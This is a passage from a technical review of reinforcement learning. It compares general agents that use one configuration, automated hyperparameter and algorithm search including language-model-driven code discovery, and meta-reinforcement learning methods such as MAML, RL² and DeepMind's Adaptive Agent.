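| Encoder learns from the value error only | −0.56 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.78 |
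| No division by the average reward | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.18 |

A researcher who worked only on Gym would probably choose the squared-error loss, which would be a bad mistake on Atari. This loss would raise MR.Q's Gym score by 0.10 to about 1.56, almost level with TD7. The confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.02 to 0.19, so it may be partly or wholly due to chance. If the gain is real, the shared reward loss accounts for roughly the whole gap between MR.Q and TD7 in Gym.

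Fujimoto and colleagues included division by the average reward to make one configuration work everywhere, but it had no clear effect on any benchmark. The Atari figure was +0.18, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.56. The prediction losses helped on all four benchmarks, which supports the idea behind the agent.

### How much tuning went into the single configurations?

The general agents' configurations, like any shared configuration, may fit the benchmarks on which their designers report results. Some settings that are not on the list of fixed hyperparameters also vary.

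DreamerV3's replay ratio is the number of stored time steps it trains on for each new one it collects. Both this ratio and the size of the network differed between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Replay ratio | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, DMLab, Atari | 32 | 200 million |
| ProcGen | 64 | 200 million |
| Atari, short runs | 128 | 200 million |
| Control from joint readings or images | 512 | 12 million |
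| BSuite | 1,024 | 200 million |

Hafner and colleagues treat the ratio and the network size as decisions about how much computation to use. They chose the ratio to fit each benchmark's step budget, and they found that the small network did as well as the large one on the control tasks. Higher ratios and larger networks also improved scores quite predictably in their tests, so they are easier for a user to choose than a learning rate. The ratio still matters, since extra updates on stored data were a large part of why a retuned Rainbow caught up with SimPLe.

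TD-MPC2 sets three of its values by formula. The discount factor depends on T, the number of decisions in an episode:

γ = (T/5 − 1) / (T/5), limited to the range from 0.95 to 0.995

The discount factor depends on episode length. It is 0.99 in the DeepMind Control Suite, where an episode has 500 decisions, and 0.95 in Meta-World, where an episode has 100. A reward 20 decisions away therefore keeps 82% of its value in the first case and 36% in the second. The number of steps before learning starts also depends on episode length, and the agent plans for eight rounds instead of six if the body has at least 20 action dimensions. Users don't have to search for these values, but they do need to know or guess the episode length.

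TD-MPC2 also relied on episodes having a fixed length, which was true in all four of its domains. Gym's episodes can end early, so Fujimoto and colleagues had to use a separate version of TD-MPC2's code for Gym.

MR.Q keeps its hyperparameters fixed across benchmarks, but the standard preprocessing differs between them. Each action lasts four frames in Atari, two steps in the DeepMind Control Suite and one in Gym. The agent sees four greyscale images at a time in Atari and three colour images in the Control Suite.

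Other agents change more than this. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) examined several agents whose designers present them as using a single configuration. Two of them, SimBa and SimBaV2, take the lower of two value estimates on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, but use one estimate elsewhere. The paper lists MR.Q as keeping both its hyperparameters and its algorithm fixed.

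Even these techniques sometimes need tuning. When Sullivan and colleagues added percentile scaling to PPO, they had to slow the running average of the percentiles, and they used different rates for the DeepMind Control Suite and Atari.

All three agents also benefited from design work done on the benchmarks themselves. Hafner and colleagues rejected other ways to balance rewards and exploration because they found no settings that were stable across domains. *From Observations to Events* (2026), which introduces the rival agent EADream, says that DreamerV3's designers tuned its world model across many hyperparameter settings. Hansen and colleagues compared versions of TD-MPC2 on three of its hardest test tasks, and Fujimoto and colleagues did their design study on the four benchmarks they report.

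Tests on tasks that played no part in the design are better evidence. Hansen and colleagues ran no TD-MPC2 experiments on MyoSuite before the ones they reported, and the agent matched or beat the other agents on nine of the ten tasks. Hafner and colleagues used DreamerV3's default hyperparameters in Minecraft, where long training runs made extensive tuning difficult. However, they changed the game so that the agent could break blocks without holding a key down for a long time and a jump lasted long enough to register. EADream has two new settings, which were chosen on six Atari games and then kept for the DeepMind Control Suite and two other benchmarks, where they also worked well.

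None of these studies retuned a general agent separately for each task, so the agents' hyperparameter sensitivity, as Adkins and colleagues define it, is unknown. Comparisons with specialised agents show how much a different algorithm can gain on one benchmark, but not how much a general agent loses by keeping its settings fixed.

### Successors and current leaders

Researchers have since extended all three agents. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). It learns to get diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, whereas DreamerV3 had no recordings and had to explore. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) removes DreamerV3's decoder, keeps nearly all its other settings, and uses one configuration across its benchmarks, which include the DeepMind Control Suite and all 50 Meta-World tasks.

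Several successors to TD-MPC2 try to close the gap between its planner and its policy. BMPC trains the policy to imitate the planner. Dream-MPC replaces random sampling with gradients that improve the policy's proposed actions. It worked better than the usual planner when combined with BMPC, but with TD-MPC2 it scored 433 on the DeepMind Control Suite, well below the 657 of TD-MPC2's own planner.

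The most recent of these comparisons, *Beyond Policy Alignment* (September 2026), tests an agent called PL-MPC on 13 HumanoidBench locomotion tasks, with one configuration for the whole main benchmark. PL-MPC had a higher average than TD-M(PC)², another TD-MPC2 successor, on eight of the 13. Its return was 387 compared with 98 on balancing on an unstable board, and 466 compared with 199 on hurdles. The standard deviations across seeds were 255 and 200, so some runs must have gained far less than the averages suggest.

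*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q to make MRS.Q. MRS.Q uses the same settings on Gym, the DeepMind Control Suite and HumanoidBench, but they differ from MR.Q's. The weight of the state loss rose from 1 to 20 and the number of critics from 2 to 10. A claim that an agent has one configuration leaves out this kind of retuning between versions.

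In June 2026, *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared MR.Q with Newt, a newer agent based on a world model. MR.Q consistently matched or beat Newt on tasks from Atari, the DeepMind Control Suite, Meta-World, ManiSkill, MuJoCo and Box2D (simple two-dimensional physics tasks). This is good evidence that MR.Q's approach works beyond its original four benchmarks.

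No single agent leads on every benchmark. For continuous control, the strongest candidates are the successors of TD-MPC2 and the MR.Q family. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview from August, still ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest agents with a world model for these tasks, but notes that robustness and transfer between tasks remain open problems. On Atari, DreamerV3 beat MR.Q when each agent learned one game at a time, and on Minecraft the Dreamer family has the best-known results. These comparisons use different tasks and training lengths, so they can't be combined into one ranking. For a new problem, the best starting point is the family that leads on the most similar benchmark, though choosing an agent this way is already a small amount of adaptation to the task.

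## Can the tuning be automated?

General agents use a single configuration across tasks, but someone had to search for that configuration, and a user who wants the best possible score on one task has to search again. Researchers often search by hand or with a grid search, which runs every combination of a few chosen values. Seven hyperparameters with three values each give 2,187 combinations. Automated methods need far fewer runs, and some change the settings while the agent is learning.

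### Searching with separate runs

Random search draws each configuration at random from ranges the researcher sets. It tends to beat a grid of the same size because only a few settings matter much on any one task. If only the learning rate matters and there are only nine runs, a grid of three learning rates and three batch sizes tests three learning rates, while nine random draws test nine. In sweeps of PPO, *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) found that one or two settings usually dominated in each environment, but which ones dominated differed between environments.

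Model-based search works like the Bayesian optimisation that tuned AlphaGo. SMAC, a widely used program, uses a random forest to predict the scores of untried configurations. The model needs data first, and Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) point out in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* that such searches typically begin with as many random trials as there are hyperparameters. With 11 hyperparameters and a budget of ten runs, the search would end before the model chose a configuration.

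Other methods save computation by stopping weak trials early. Successive halving might train 16 configurations for a sixteenth of the full length, drop the worse half, double the training length and repeat until one configuration is left. The search uses as much computation as three full runs. However, it drops configurations that start slowly but would end well. Hyperband reduces this risk by repeating the procedure with different numbers of starting configurations, so that some trials train for longer before the first cut. DEHB adds an evolutionary method that builds new configurations from good earlier ones.

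### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed a search that takes no longer than a single training run, if there are enough processors:

1. Train several agents in parallel, each with random settings.
2. After a certain number of learning updates, compare their scores.
3. Replace the weights and settings of each weak agent with those of a strong one.
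4. Change the copied settings slightly at random, and continue training.

In *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training* (2020), the bottom 20% of agents copy the top 20%. The tuning method then multiplies the copied settings by 0.8 or 1.2, so a learning rate of 0.001 would become 0.0008 or 0.0012.

The result is a schedule of settings, which can do better than any fixed choice. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with two numbers, a and b, that both start at 0.9. The score is 1.2 − (a² + b²), so the best values are zero. One setting shrinks only a during training, and another shrinks only b. A run that keeps either setting throughout ends with a score of 1.2 − 0.81, or 0.39. A run that shrinks a first and then switches can reach the maximum of 1.2.

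Population-based training has settings of its own, and the interval between comparisons matters a lot. Chebykin and colleagues tested different intervals on Brax, a physics simulator. Intervals of 10% or 33% of training worked best on Humanoid, while 1% or 3.3% worked best on Hopper. Their own version, IPBT, starts with short intervals. When progress stalls, it doubles the interval and restarts, keeping part of what the networks have learned.

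IPBT's own settings stayed the same across eight tasks, four in image classification and four with PPO on Brax, with a budget of eight full runs per task. It clearly beat random search, SMAC and a parallel version of successive halving. An earlier variant, BG-PBT, scored slightly higher when the researchers picked its best interval for each task, but the difference was not statistically significant, and picking the interval took four times as much computation.

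### Meta-gradients

Meta-gradient methods adjust settings within a single run. Because the weights after a learning update depend on the settings used in that update, the agent can calculate how a small change in a setting would have affected how well it performed afterwards. It then moves the setting in the direction that would have improved performance.

Suppose an agent has one weight, w, and its loss is (w − 5)². At w = 0 the slope of the loss is −10, so an update with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 1, where the slope is −8. Each extra unit of learning rate would have moved w another 10, so the slope of the new loss with respect to the learning rate is −8 × 10 = −80. A higher learning rate would therefore have reduced the loss further. If the agent subtracts 0.0005 times this slope from the learning rate, the learning rate rises from 0.1 to 0.14. A real agent measures the loss after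 the update on new experience, and it can adjust the discount factor or λ in the same way.

Meta-gradients work directly only for settings that affect the update smoothly, which excludes the number of layers. Eimer and colleagues add that the method needs extra computation and access to the algorithm's gradients. It also introduces new settings, such as the 0.0005 in the example. Eimer and colleagues left meta-gradients out of their experiments and compared only methods that treat the agent as a black box.

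### Automated search against hand tuning

Eimer and colleagues tuned PPO on three Brax tasks and IDAAC, then one of the leading ProcGen agents, on three ProcGen games. Each search had a budget of 16 or 64 full training runs. IDAAC's designers had used 810 runs to tune it by hand, but it is unknown how many runs went into tuning the Brax baseline. The table gives each method's average rank, where 1 is best.

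| Method | Brax, 16 runs | Brax, 64 runs | ProcGen, 16 runs | ProcGen, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Hand tuning | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Random search | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

DEHB matched or beat hand tuning on ProcGen with less than a twelfth of the runs. Its lead is small, because with three environments a difference of 0.3 in average rank amounts to one place in one of them, so the saving in computation is the more convincing result. Population-based methods were less reliable, and one of them, BGT, did poorly with so few runs.

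The same study shows that a search can overfit to the seeds it used. The researchers tuned PPO on Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum in as few steps as possible, so lower scores are better. They then tested the chosen configurations on new seeds.

| Seeds per configuration | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
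| 1 | 78 | 137 | 71 | 341 |
| 3 | 88 | 99 | 76 | 381 |
| 5 | 89 | 117 | 79 | 465 |
| 10 | 108 | 100 | 156 | 465 |

DEHB scored better than random search during tuning in the first three rows, but far worse on new seeds in all four. A paper that reported only tuning scores would have picked the wrong method. Using more seeds per configuration did not fix this for DEHB, and the other searches sometimes got worse with five or ten seeds, because each configuration then takes more compute to test. Like Patterson and colleagues, Eimer and colleagues recommend testing on new seeds. They also want researchers to report the tuning seeds and search ranges.

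### ARLBench

Studies of automated search are hard to compare because each uses different agents, tasks and search ranges. Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) built a common test, *ARLBench*. They ran 256 configurations each of PPO, DQN and SAC, with ten seeds per configuration, on up to 21 environments per algorithm, for more than 100,000 runs in total. For each algorithm, they then picked the small set of environments that best predicted a configuration's average rank on all of them. Five environments were enough for PPO and DQN, and four for SAC, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.95.

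A search of 32 runs with ten seeds each takes 937 GPU-hours on these subsets, using fast code written for the purpose. The same search would take 8,163 GPU-hours with a standard library on the full set of environments.

Becktepe and colleagues then compared random search, population-based training, SMAC, and SMAC combined with Hyperband, each with a budget of 32 runs. The two versions of SMAC had the best average scores, but only because they did better on DQN. On PPO no method clearly won, and on SAC random search did about as well as SMAC. Population-based training did worst overall.

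The researchers were surprised by how small SMAC's lead over random search was, since it usually does better on ordinary machine learning problems. One possible reason is that neighbouring configurations can give very different results. For DQN on Cartpole, some of the best settings are next to ones that almost fail, which makes scores hard for a model to predict. Eimer and colleagues had found that scores mostly changed smoothly with the settings, though they tested fewer environments. IPBT's good results came from a smaller budget and a different set of tasks, so the best search method also seems to depend on the problem.

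### RLDiscover

Automated reinforcement learning includes choosing the algorithm and designing the states, actions and rewards, as well as tuning hyperparameters (Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues, 2022, *Automated Reinforcement Learning*). *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses a language model to rewrite the algorithm's code separately for each task.

The system starts from a working version of SAC, PPO or DQN, and keeps the network size and hyperparameters fixed. The model can rewrite five functions:

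- how the agent transforms its observations
- how it computes the targets for its value estimates
- the critic's loss
- the policy's loss
- bonuses added to the reward to encourage exploration

For DQN, which has no separate policy network, the policy's loss stays fixed.

At first the language model changes one function at a time. The system chooses the function whose changes have helped most so far, with a bonus for functions it has seldom tried. It then merges the best versions, and the model may change several functions at once. After each round, the system updates the model's prompt with short notes on what worked.

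Testing every program fully would be too expensive, so RLDiscover does it in three stages. These are the averages per search on six locomotion tasks:

| Stage | Training steps | Seeds | Programs tested | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 50,000 | 1 | 230 | 37 |
| Second test | 200,000 | 2 | about 18 | 21 |
| Full training | 1 million | 3 | 5 | 29 |

The staged search takes about 87 GPU-hours in total. Li and colleagues estimate that fully training all 230 programs would take about 1,330. A more realistic alternative is to use the same amount of computation to fully test fewer programs. For SAC, that was enough to test 13 programs and gave an average normalised score of 0.70 on four tasks, compared with 0.78 for the staged search. On both PPO tasks, however, full testing did better. The full-testing runs also used a simpler search that rewrote the whole program from the start,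 so the stages alone don't explain the difference on SAC.

Short tests can also reject programs that learn slowly at first. *LLMZero* (2026) describes a similar shortcut for training language models with reinforcement learning. Its agents search for training strategies on sets of 5,000 examples, and it is not yet known whether those strategies work at full scale.

### RLDiscover's gains over two sets of baselines

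Li and colleagues report gains on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with a median of 39.8% for SAC, 83.6% for PPO and 32.1% for DQN. The largest gain, 363 times the baseline, comes from a Meta-World task where the robot arm pushes an object. The baseline scored 5, and the three runs of the new program scored 240, 4,459 and 776. On a task where the arm picks up and places an object, only one run in three learned anything.

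The size of the gains depends heavily on the starting point. The researchers ran the SAC search twice on nine locomotion tasks, first from their own implementation and then from stronger open-source implementations. The table gives average returns before and after each search.

| Task | Own SAC | After search | Gain | Open-source SAC | After search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 302 | 647 | 114.0% | 713 | 856 | 20.0% |
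| Walker walk | 680 | 971 | 42.9% | 968 | 973 | 0.5% |
| Walker run | 488 | 586 | 20.1% | 753 | 773 | 2.6% |
| Quadruped walk | 932 | 940 | 0.9% | 925 | 941 | 1.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,094 | 9,054 | 77.7% | 11,002 | 11,065 | 0.6% |
| Hopper | 2,475 | 2,781 | 12.4% | 2,361 | 2,833 | 20.0% |
| Walker2d | 3,883 | 5,430 | 39.8% | 4,672 | 4,690 | 0.4% |
| Ant | 3,733 | 3,786 | 1.4% | 4,075 | 5,189 | 27.3% |
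| Humanoid | 4,999 | 5,281 | 5.6% | 5,166 | 5,644 | 9.3% |
| Median gain | | | 20.1% | | | 2.6% |

The median gain falls from about 20% to 2.6% with the stronger baselines. On four of the nine tasks, the program found by searching from the researchers' own SAC scored below the unmodified open-source SAC. Their HalfCheetah baseline is especially weak. The SAC in the software library *Mighty* (Mohan, Eimer and colleagues, 2026) reaches about 10,600 on that task after the same number of steps.

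Six of the nine gains over the stronger baselines are smaller than the combined spread across seeds, so they could easily be due to chance. All nine are positive, which is some evidence of a real effect, but picking the best of five finalists also raises scores. Li and colleagues reran the winning programs before reporting them, but used the same three seed numbers as in the search.

They also did not compare RLDiscover with an ordinary hyperparameter search. A full test with three seeds takes 5.8 GPU-hours, so 87 GPU-hours would be enough to test 15 configurations of the baseline, close to the smaller budget that Eimer and colleagues gave DEHB. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain requires new code.

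### What the programs contain and where they transfer

Many of the programs use similar ideas. Of the best SAC programs for the 17 tasks, 16 replace the critic's squared error with a loss that limits the effect of large errors. With the Huber loss, for example, an error of 10 affects the weights no more than an error of 1. All five PPO programs and three of the four DQN programs make the same kind of change. Eleven SAC programs compress observations with symlog or a similar function. The original DQN already used the Huber loss and DreamerV3 already used symlog, so the search mostly combined and adjusted known techniques.

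Other parts fit one task closely. In Meta-World, the programs rewrite the robot's observations into features for that task, such as distances, contact and alignment for opening a drawer. Researchers used to design this kind of feature by hand.

To test whether the programs work on other tasks, Li and colleagues ran four of them on the nine locomotion tasks. The changes are in normalised score, averaged over the eight tasks not used in the search.

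| Task the program came from | Other tasks improved | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 7 of 8 | +0.157 |
| Walker walk | 7 of 8 | +0.097 |
| Quadruped walk | 6 of 8 | +0.083 |
| Walker2d | 2 of 8 | −0.134 |

The Walker2d program changed its behaviour at fixed step counts, which suited the task it came from. The quadruped program based its schedule on the fraction of training completed, so the schedule fits runs of any length. Li and colleagues have since replaced the Walker2d program with a better one, which they did not test on the other tasks.

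These improvements are all measured against the researchers' own SAC. The Humanoid program raises the normalised HalfCheetah score from 0.34 to 0.48, which is a return of about 7,200, but the open-source SAC gets 11,002 without any search.

### Language models that run the experiments

Somebody still has to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well language models do this. The model being tested proposes an experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it on one GPU, and the model uses the results to plan the next one. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of GPU time. The eight tasks come from AI research, such as training language models and choosing their training data, and the published descriptions include no control benchmarks.

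The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computation (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the processor time to reach a comparable score. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary.

Much of this work resembles benchmark tuning. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. The less efficient models mostly submitted known recipes with tuned settings, and the more efficient ones mostly submitted combinations of known components. Of the experts' submissions, 92% also fell into these two groups.

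Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, a weakness that would matter more in reinforcement learning, where results vary so much between seeds. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored gains smaller than that variation. The models also depended on a clear score. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

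### Does automation remove per-task adaptation?

Automation has so far reduced the work of adapting to each task but has not eliminated it. DEHB needs fewer trials than a manual grid search, early stopping shortens most trials, and a language model can do the planning. But each search still produces a configuration, schedule or program for one task, and the next task needs another search. Most of these methods also need a score for every trial and the ability to restart, so they don't solve the problem of the water treatment plant. Meta-gradients avoid restarts but must still adapt the settings again in every run.

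Some of the human choices have also shifted from the algorithm itself to the method that tunes or discovers it. People set the ranges for a random search, the interval for population-based training and the rules for promoting programs in RLDiscover. Li and colleagues calibrated those rules on SAC and claim an advantage for staged testing only there. A related paper, *AGAR* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), counts five hand-set constants in this kind of program search and proposes using reinforcement learning to set them.

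Reusing the result of one search on many tasks could reduce adaptation more, and the transfer test suggests that this might lose little performance. On the eight locomotion tasks other than Humanoid, the programs found by a separate search for each task improved on the researchers' own SAC by an average of 0.168 in normalised score. The single Humanoid program improved on it by 0.157. Eight searches at 87 GPU-hours each would therefore have gained only about 0.01 over reusing one program. This comparison is biased towards the Humanoid program, because it was the best of four on these same tasks. Both averages are also relative to a weak baseline.

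A search could also aim for a general algorithm from the start. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) prompted a language model to write one algorithm that handles both discrete and continuous actions without manual edits. The computation for such a search is spread over every task that later uses the algorithm, so the search reduces per-task adaptation only if the algorithm works on tasks that were not used in the search.

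## How does meta-reinforcement learning teach an agent to adapt?

Automated searches usually start over for each new task. Meta-reinforcement learning instead trains an agent on many tasks in one long run, so that the agent can then learn a new task of the same kind within a few episodes. It has two loops. The inner loop learns a single task by turning the agent's experience so far into a policy. The outer loop runs the inner loop on many tasks and changes it so that the resulting policies earn more reward.

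### The objective

Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give a general objective for the outer loop. In slightly simpler notation, it is to maximise

J(θ) = average over tasks M drawn from p(M) of [ average over D of ( G(τ_K+1) + … + G(τ_H) ) ]

- M is a task, and p(M) is the distribution from which training draws its tasks. The tasks normally share the same observations and actions but differ in their rewards, their starting states or how the environment responds to an action.
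- θ stands for everything the outer loop trains. It determines the inner loop, written f_θ, which takes the episodes so far and produces the policy for the next one.
- H is the number of episodes the agent gets in one task, τ_h is the h-th of these, and D is all of them together. The average over D covers the chance events in the episodes.
- G(τ) is the discounted return of an episode.
- K is the number of episodes at the start that don't count.

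If K is 0, the agent has to collect rewards while it is still finding out what the task is. With a larger K, the first K episodes don't count toward its score, so it can use them to practice and take risks.

### A two-armed bandit

Suppose each task is a bandit with two arms, A and B. Each arm's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1 when the task begins and then stays fixed. The agent gets ten pulls, and all of them count. Each pull is an episode of one step, so H is 10 and K is 0. The agent is a neural network with a memory, and before each pull it receives its last action and the reward that followed.

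| Strategy | Average total over ten pulls |
|---|---|
| Always pull the same arm | 5.00 |
| Try both arms, then keep the better one | 6.33 |
| Try B only if A pays less than 0.75, then keep the better one | 6.41 |
| Know the better arm from the start | 6.67 |

The outer loop can be an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises the total reward over the ten pulls. Early in training, the agent pulls arms more or less at random. When it happens to try both arms and stay with the better one, it gets more reward, so training makes this behaviour more likely.

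After training, the weights stay fixed. In a new bandit where A gives a reward of 0.3 and B gives 0.8, the agent pulls A, then B, and then B eight more times. In another bandit, where A gives 0.6 and B gives 0.2, it pulls A, then B, and returns to A. Only the contents of the agent's memory differ in the two cases. Nobody has to choose a learning rate or an exploration rate for either bandit.

With enough training, the agent could also learn the slightly better strategy in the third row. If A gives a reward of x, staying with it earns 9x over the remaining nine pulls, while trying B earns 4.5 + 4x² on average, so trying B is better when x is below 0.75. If the first two pulls didn't count (K = 2), the agent would lose no reward by trying both arms and should always do so.

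### Learning a starting point

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, keeps an ordinary policy gradient method as its inner loop and learns the weights from which that method starts. Let J_i(θ) be the return on task i of a policy with weights θ, estimated from a few episodes. The inner loop takes one gradient step on each task:

φ_i = θ + α × (gradient of J_i at θ)

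The agent then collects new episodes with each adapted policy φ_i, and the outer loop updates the shared starting point:

θ ← θ + β × (gradient with respect to θ of the sum of J_i(φ_i) over the tasks)

α and β are the learning rates of the two loops. The outer loop measures returns after adaptation but changes the weights from before it, so its gradient has to pass through the inner update, as in the meta-gradient methods that adjust a learning rate during training.

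The best starting point for adaptation can be far from the best policy on average. Take an agent with a single weight and two tasks, with returns of −θ² and −4(θ − 10)². The first task is best solved at 0 and the second at 10. With α = 0.1, the totals over both tasks are:

| Starting weight | Total return before adapting | Total return after one step on each task |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −80 | −41.6 |
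| 2 | −260 | −12.8 |

Without adaptation, 8 is the best compromise. With adaptation, one step covers 80% of the distance to the second task's solution, because that task has a steep gradient, but only 20% of the distance to the first task's solution. MAML therefore places the starting point near the solution of the first task, which is slower to learn.

### Adapting through memory

RL², short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning", works like the bandit agent. Its policy is a recurrent network that receives the current state, the last action and the last reward. The network's memory carries over from one episode to the next and resets only when a new task begins. The outer loop trains the network with a standard algorithm such as PPO, and the agent adapts to each task by updating its memory.

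VariBAD separates working out the task from acting in it. One network turns the agent's experience into a belief, a probability distribution over a few hidden numbers that describe the task. The network learns to do this by helping to predict rewards and next states. The policy receives the belief along with the state, so it can act differently while the task is still uncertain. In the bandit, the belief would be an estimate of each arm's reward, along with how sure the agent is of it. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) report in *METTA* that VariBAD learned slowly on a maze that gives a reward only at the goal. They suggest that the agent has little evidence for updating its belief until it first reaches the goal.

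Algorithm Distillation (Laskin and colleagues, 2022) records the whole learning process of ordinary reinforcement learning agents on many tasks, from their first poor attempts to their last good ones. It then trains a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Because the actions improve over each history, the transformer has to learn to improve as well, and it can do so on a new task without changing its weights.

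Beck and colleagues describe a trade-off between MAML and RL². RL² can change its behaviour after every step and approximates the best possible strategy for the tasks in its training distribution, but it may do badly on tasks outside it. MAML can update only after finishing whole episodes, but its inner loop is a general learning method that, under some conditions, can learn any task given enough steps.

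### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind scaled up the memory approach. They trained the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. A task combines a layout of terrain and objects, a goal, sometimes a second player, and a set of production rules. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come close together. The rules can be hidden, so the agent has to experiment to find out which objects to combine. It earns rewards only when the goal is satisfied.

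Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent's memory doesn't. AdA had between one and six attempts at each training task, and its training relied on three components:

- **Memory.** A transformer looks back over about 1,800 steps of experience. An ordinary recurrent network of the same size failed to adapt, although adding attention to it recovered most of the difference.
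- **A curriculum.** Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. One filter compares the agent's score with that of a policy that does nothing. Another keeps an archive of the tasks on which the agent seems to fall furthest short of what it could achieve. Either one did much better than choosing tasks at random.
- **Distillation.** For the first 4 billion steps, a smaller trained agent acts as a teacher. Without it, a transformer with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million.

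AdA trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks, and its weights then stayed fixed. Extra attempts raised its score on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same distribution. On a task where combining the wrong objects leads to a dead end, it tried different pairs in its first attempts and then repeated the successful sequence more efficiently.

The researchers also compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-designed tasks. Both median scores rose over successive attempts, and AdA's rose at least as steeply as the humans'. The human players reported lag, so the gap in absolute scores is less reliable than the rate of improvement. Humans could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't. One required using an object as a tool to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand.

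The length of training trials also limited what AdA learned. When trained on trials of up to six attempts, it stopped improving after about 13 attempts. Training with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory let it keep improving for more than half an hour. AdA can adapt quickly across a huge range of tasks, but all of them, including the hand-designed ones, use the objects and rules of one simulated world.

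### Held-out tasks in Meta-World

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) offers a harder test. Each of its 50 tasks is a family of variations, with many positions for the object and the goal. It defines three tests for meta-learning. ML1 uses one family and tests the agent on new positions within it. ML10 trains on ten families and ML45 on 45, and both then test on five families that the agent has never seen.

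| Method | ML10, training families | ML10, held-out families | ML45, training families | ML45, held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70.0% | 33.3% |

RL² learned the ten training families far better than MAML, but its success rate on the held-out families was only about four points higher. These are the highest success rates reached during training, so they somewhat overstate the performance of both methods.

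Later results were hard to compare with these because at some point the maintainers replaced the benchmark's reward functions without documenting the change. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, recovered both versions. The old rewards went up to about 1,200 per step for picking up and placing an object, while the new ones lie between 0 and 10 on every task.

The damage was clearest in comparisons of multi-task agents, which learn a fixed set of tasks and know which one they face. In one published table, a method called MOORE had a success rate of 88.7% on ten tasks, measured with the new rewards, while another method, soft modularisation, had 71.8%, measured with the old ones. When McLean and colleagues ran both methods on the new rewards, MOORE scored 83.2% and soft modularisation 84.9%.

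The meta-learning experiments used MAML and RL² with ten seeds and gave each agent ten episodes of practice on a held-out task. MAML did about as well with either set of rewards, and RL² matched it with the new ones. RL² did much worse with the old rewards, probably because its network receives the raw reward as an input and the old rewards varied so much in size. Success on the held-out families was modest throughout. MAML did no better with 25 or 45 training families than with ten, though the larger sets may have different test families.

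*Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) introduced GLiBRL, which updates its belief about the task with an exact formula, whereas VariBAD uses an approximation. GLiBRL had the highest overall success rate on ML10 and ML45 among the methods compared. When the methods were ranked on each ML10 task family, however, MAML had a slightly better average rank (2.25) than GLiBRL (2.50).

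In October 2026, Najar and colleagues reported success rates above 50% for METTA on the held-out families of both benchmarks. METTA has a small memory network that takes a gradient step at every time step within an episode. METTA also stores a summary of each episode for use in later ones. It outperformed other methods by up to about 40 percentage points, but those methods ran with the default settings from their published code.

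It is also unclear how much of METTA's success on ML10 comes from adapting. Najar and colleagues show the agent the position of the goal, whereas Meta-World+ hides it from meta-learning agents. When they switched off the memory's gradient steps, the ML10 score barely changed, but performance dropped sharply in a maze with rare rewards and on an ML1 pushing task with a hidden goal. When the agent can see the goal, it mostly has to recognise which task family it is facing, so the ML10 result reflects the skills it acquired in training more than its ability to learn a new task.

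### Outside the training distribution

The bandit shows why new kinds of task are difficult. Suppose the two payoffs always add up to 1 during training. One pull of A then reveals both, so the agent learns to stay with A if it pays more than 0.5 and otherwise switch permanently to B. This earns 7.25 on average. On bandits with independent payoffs, the same rule earns 6.13, less than trying both arms and keeping the better one. If A pays 0.4 and B pays 0.1, the agent abandons the better arm. B's low payoff shows that the payoffs no longer add up to 1, but the agent didn't learn in training how to respond.

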